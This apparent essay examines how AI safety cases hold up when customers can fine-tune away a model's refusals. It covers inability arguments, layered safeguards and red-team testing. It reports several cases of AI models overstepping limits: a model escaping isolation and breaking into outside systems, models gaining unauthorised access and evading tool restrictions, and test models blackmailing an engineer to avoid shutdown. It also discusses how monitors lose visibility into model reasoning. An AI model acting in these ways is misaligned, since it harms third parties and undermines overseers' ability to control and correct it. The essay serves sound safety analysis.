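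*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a British military standard's definition of a safety case, which shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot therefore doesn't automatically cover a service that lets customers retrain the chatbot.

The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues also recommends that someone write an opposing "risk case", and that auditors keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. AI companies do not yet meet this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

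### A case that rests on refusals

The simplest safety case against misuse has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model could help somebody cause serious harm if it answered every request.
2. The model refuses requests for that kind of help.
3. Tests show that it refuses.
4. Selling access to the model is therefore safe.

The conclusion also assumes something not on the list, that the model people use behaves like the model the provider tested. This assumption can fail in several ways.

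| What happens | What is no longer true | What is still true |
|---|---|---|
| A customer deliberately removes the refusals | That the model in use refuses harmful requests | The original model refuses them, and the provider runs both versions |
| Harmless fine-tuning weakens the refusals | That the provider's test results describe the model in use | The model may still refuse most harmful requests |
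| Somebody steals the weights | That the provider controls how people run the model | The stolen copy refuses until the thief retrains it |

The provider's tests of the original model may be accurate, but they don't show how the model behaves after a customer removes its refusals. Testing the original more thoroughly wouldn't help. Accidental erosion of refusals is easier to deal with, because tests of each fine-tuned version can catch it.

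Of the three, theft weakens this argument the most, because a thief also escapes the provider's filters, monitoring and bans. Protecting the weights is therefore part of any safety case for a dangerous closed model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and a requirement that several people approve access among the company's protections for unreleased weights.

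Test results can also mislead when nobody has changed the model. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model might refuse more reliably during tests. Users may also put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than testers did.

### What open-weight models can support

Once a customer has stripped a closed model, it is false that the model refuses harmful requests, and no open-weight release can make it true. The provider can, however, give up that premise and make a different argument:

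1. Without its refusals, the model is no more useful for causing serious harm than an open-weight model.
2. Tests of both models without refusals show this in each dangerous subject.
3. People who might misuse the closed model could use the open-weight one instead.
4. Selling access to the closed model therefore adds little harm.

Removing refusals doesn't affect this argument, because none of its premises relies on them. But the argument supports only the conclusion that the closed model adds little harm, not that it is safe, since the open-weight model may itself be dangerous.

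The provider also has to make the argument separately for each model and subject. It works well for GPT-4.1 in hacking but would probably fail for Claude Fable 5.2, and in biology there isn't enough current evidence for the second premise.

The main claim in the 2025 example safety case by Clymer and colleagues is that an AI assistant doesn't *increase* risk above a threshold. Capable open-weight models support this claim by making the increase smaller, but they don't support the further claim that the developer's safeguards will stay in place. A developer who reported only the small increase could give the impression that its safeguards were working when they had failed.

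### Showing that a model can't do the harm

A safety case doesn't need to rely on refusals if the model isn't capable of the harm. Clymer and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument. Testers assume the model is completely unrestricted, as if the developer had published its weights, and list the ways someone could use it to cause a catastrophe. They then design safer tasks that require the same abilities, and show that the model fails them even after they fine-tune it to succeed.

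Because the testers have already fine-tuned the model, a customer who removes its refusals shouldn't discover anything dangerous. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way. The main difficulty is that outsiders might find a better method than the testers, for example by connecting the model to more effective software.

Inability arguments are becoming harder to make as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Developers can't make an inability argument about hacking for a model like that.

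Developers can try to restore the argument by limiting what a model knows. They can filter the training data, or they can use a method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* to confine knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to particular modules, which they can switch off. If a provider offered fine-tuning only with those modules off, removing refusals would expose much less harmful knowledge. The provider would still have to show that customers couldn't train the knowledge back in.

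Partly limiting a model's skills isn't enough to support an inability argument. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it held back some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, leaving them at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5. This made the model less capable than it might have been, but didn't show that there was any particular task it couldn't do.

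### Relying on several safeguards

If a model is dangerous and customers can remove its refusals, the provider has to rely on external safeguards.

| Basis of the safety case | If a customer removes the refusals | If somebody steals the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the harm, even after fine-tuning | Still holds | Still holds, unless the thief can train the model better than the testers did |
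| The model refuses | Fails | Fails once the thief removes the refusals |
| Several external safeguards stop misuse | Holds if they are strong enough without refusals | Fails |

The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues shows how such a safety case works. The developer accepts from the start that the assistant would be dangerous without protection, and then adds six safeguards:

- training the assistant to refuse
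- checking customers' identities
- filtering both requests and answers
- banning repeat offenders and reporting the worst cases to the police
- paying people who report jailbreaks
- updating the assistant and its filters every day to block known jailbreaks

The developer pays testers, called a red team, to get past these safeguards and records how long the testers take to get harmful requests answered. This shows how long the safeguards would delay a real attacker. In this example, the attacker is assumed to be a novice with less than $30,000.

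The whole argument depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That is reasonable if customers can use only the finished assistant. But if the developer also sells fine-tuning, customers can remove the refusal training, as Henderson and colleagues' experiment showed. They might also undo some of the daily updates, because part of each update changes the assistant's weights. They couldn't remove the filters, identity checks or bans.

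The developer could repair this safety case without starting again. The example already requires the red team to have at least the attackers' resources. If attackers can fine-tune the assistant, the red team should be able to as well, and the developer should judge the remaining safeguards by how well they work once the assistant's refusals are removed.

A hypothetical example shows why this test matters. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests, of which the model's refusals alone would stop 950 and the filters alone would stop 900. If the two safeguards fail independently, only 5 requests get past both. Without refusals, 100 get through, which is 20 times as many. A provider whose safety case assumed that at most 20 would get through would need better filters before it could offer fine-tuning.

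The safeguards may not be independent, because a cleverly disguised request could get past both the refusals and the filter. In the worst case, all 50 requests that get past the refusals also get past the filter. Removing the refusals then only doubles the number that get through, but the original protection was ten times weaker than the provider thought. Whether or not the safeguards are independent, 100 requests get through once the refusals are gone, so a provider of fine-tuning needs to measure this number.

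Providers also have to respond quickly when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody found a jailbreak that worked for every request. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold because novices needed time to carry out an attack. The developer had promised to fix such problems within a month, which was fast enough. They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is much harder to make for harms that take only a few requests or happen quickly.

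### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

OpenAI no longer expects any single safeguard to be enough. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend), isolation from other systems, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while it is training a model, because it believes alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once the public can use the model, OpenAI relies more on alignment, automated filters and investigations after the fact. Investigators look across accounts for people using its models for cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation.

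Customers who fine-tune a model therefore change its behaviour at the stage when OpenAI depends on that behaviour more. Filters and investigations then have to make up for any refusals the customers remove. This will matter less to OpenAI once its fine-tuning service closes, but any provider that offers fine-tuning has the same problem.

Two incidents at OpenAI show why one layer of protection isn't enough, although they involved models misbehaving rather than people misusing them. In July 2026, an internal research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's new isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. 日本時事新聞 reports that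 OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers.

OpenAI's rules leave some uncertainty about fine-tuned versions of its models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. Customers removing refusals is an obvious condition to include. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must also revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities. Removing refusals might not count as such a change, because it mainly affects which requests a model answers, but it could still greatly increase the risk.

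*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its main, generally available models, and it doesn't fully fit some specialised models. This leaves unclear what standard applies to a version that a customer has fine-tuned. Even if Anthropic wanted the constitution to apply, the customer's training could have changed the behaviour that Anthropic's training produced.

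Anthropic doesn't rely on the constitution alone for the most dangerous subjects. Its safety documentation for Claude Fable 5, which Breunig quotes, describes visible interventions for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. It also describes hidden limits on AI research, but Anthropic dropped those limits after criticism. The visible interventions can switch a user to a different model. If a separate system decides when to switch, fine-tuning Fable 5 wouldn't necessarily disable that system.

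### Does easy removal show that a model was never safe?

Even if a few dollars of training can turn a polite assistant into one that helps with anything, its earlier good behaviour was not necessarily superficial.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so the answers a model gives after its refusals are removed don't show that the original would have given the same answers. Easy removal also doesn't show that the refusals were ineffective before fine-tuning.

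Easy removal of a model's good behaviour doesn't show that the model was never safe, because a small amount of training can also improve behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how a fairly small set of examples almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. By the same reasoning, this result would show that Sonnet 4 had never been unsafe. If somebody could train a model in either direction, the reasoning would imply that it had never been safe and had never been unsafe, which is a contradiction.

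Easy removal is still some evidence about how deep the training goes, meaning how far good behaviour extends to situations unlike those in training. But it is weak evidence if fine-tuning would also remove refusals from a model with deeper training. Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to have shallow or deep safety training, and that cheap fine-tuning removes refusals from 95% of shallow models and 80% of deep ones. Seeing somebody remove the refusals would then raise the chance that the training was shallow from 50% to only

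0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

These percentages are invented. The evidence would be stronger if deep training made refusals much harder to remove. Comparing refusals with other traits would also help. If removing refusals took far less training than removing a model's ability to speak French, for example, that would suggest the refusals were unusually fragile.

The fragility of refusals can matter to a safety case even if the original model behaves well. If the provider plans to keep training the model, or to let customers do so, the model must still behave well after that training, so the provider has more reason to worry than if it planned to leave the model unchanged.

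### Evidence from models that nobody had stripped

Watching what an original model does is the most direct way to learn whether it is safe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

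More serious incidents happened earlier in the year. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times, after a misconfigured test environment connected them to the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards in all these cases.

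Nothing stopped the models partly because the safeguards were off, but Anthropic also blames two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. These incidents are better evidence of problems with Claude's underlying behaviour than a model with its refusals removed would be, because nobody was trying to train Claude to misbehave. They don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, when the safeguards are on.

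Serious problems are compatible with a fairly positive view of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged that most models at the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. However, this was one researcher's judgement, made before the incidents of 2026.

### How deep safety training goes

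Anthropic had already seen that good behaviour in one setting might not carry over to another. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations. The models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they could take actions, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training left gaps, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on patterns learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

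The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the AI not taking the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

They then tried a new set of examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI in these examples never had to act on a dilemma of its own, but the new set worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using 1/28 as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

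| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| Examples like the tests, with good actions | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 1% |

In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. So safety training can affect behaviour well beyond its training examples, and further training doesn't always erase the effect.

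These results don't show that the improvements would survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. Anthropic's later training had other aims, while a customer removing a model's refusals chooses examples that train directly against them. The experiments also used older models, and the main tests measured how an AI acts in fictional dilemmas rather than whether it refuses to help with weapons.

They do contain a warning for safety cases that rely on test scores. Training on examples like the tests improved the scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations very different from the tests it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A provider could make the same mistake with refusals if it trained a model on requests that resembled its own safety test.

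Other researchers have had more success at fixing specific problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, so the results are less informative about failures that nobody has thought to test for.

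Two models can also learn different things from the same safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values, even though their later training was identical. A provider therefore can't tell how deeply a model has learned to behave well from the last stage of its training alone. The finding also suggests that earlier training may affect what a customer's fine-tuning does to a model, but the study tested alignment training rather than attempts to undo it.

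Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic assessment in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods generalise much better than others. "Often" isn't a measured rate, but the judgement comes from people who investigate these failures at a company that has good reason to want its training to work.

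If that assessment is right, a model could behave badly in an unfamiliar situation even if nobody had fine-tuned it. Its provider would then need external safeguards whether or not it offered fine-tuning.

Some of those safeguards are also getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic is developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead. But fine-tuning can change that activity too, so providers would need to check that a monitor built for the original model still works on a customer's fine-tuned version.
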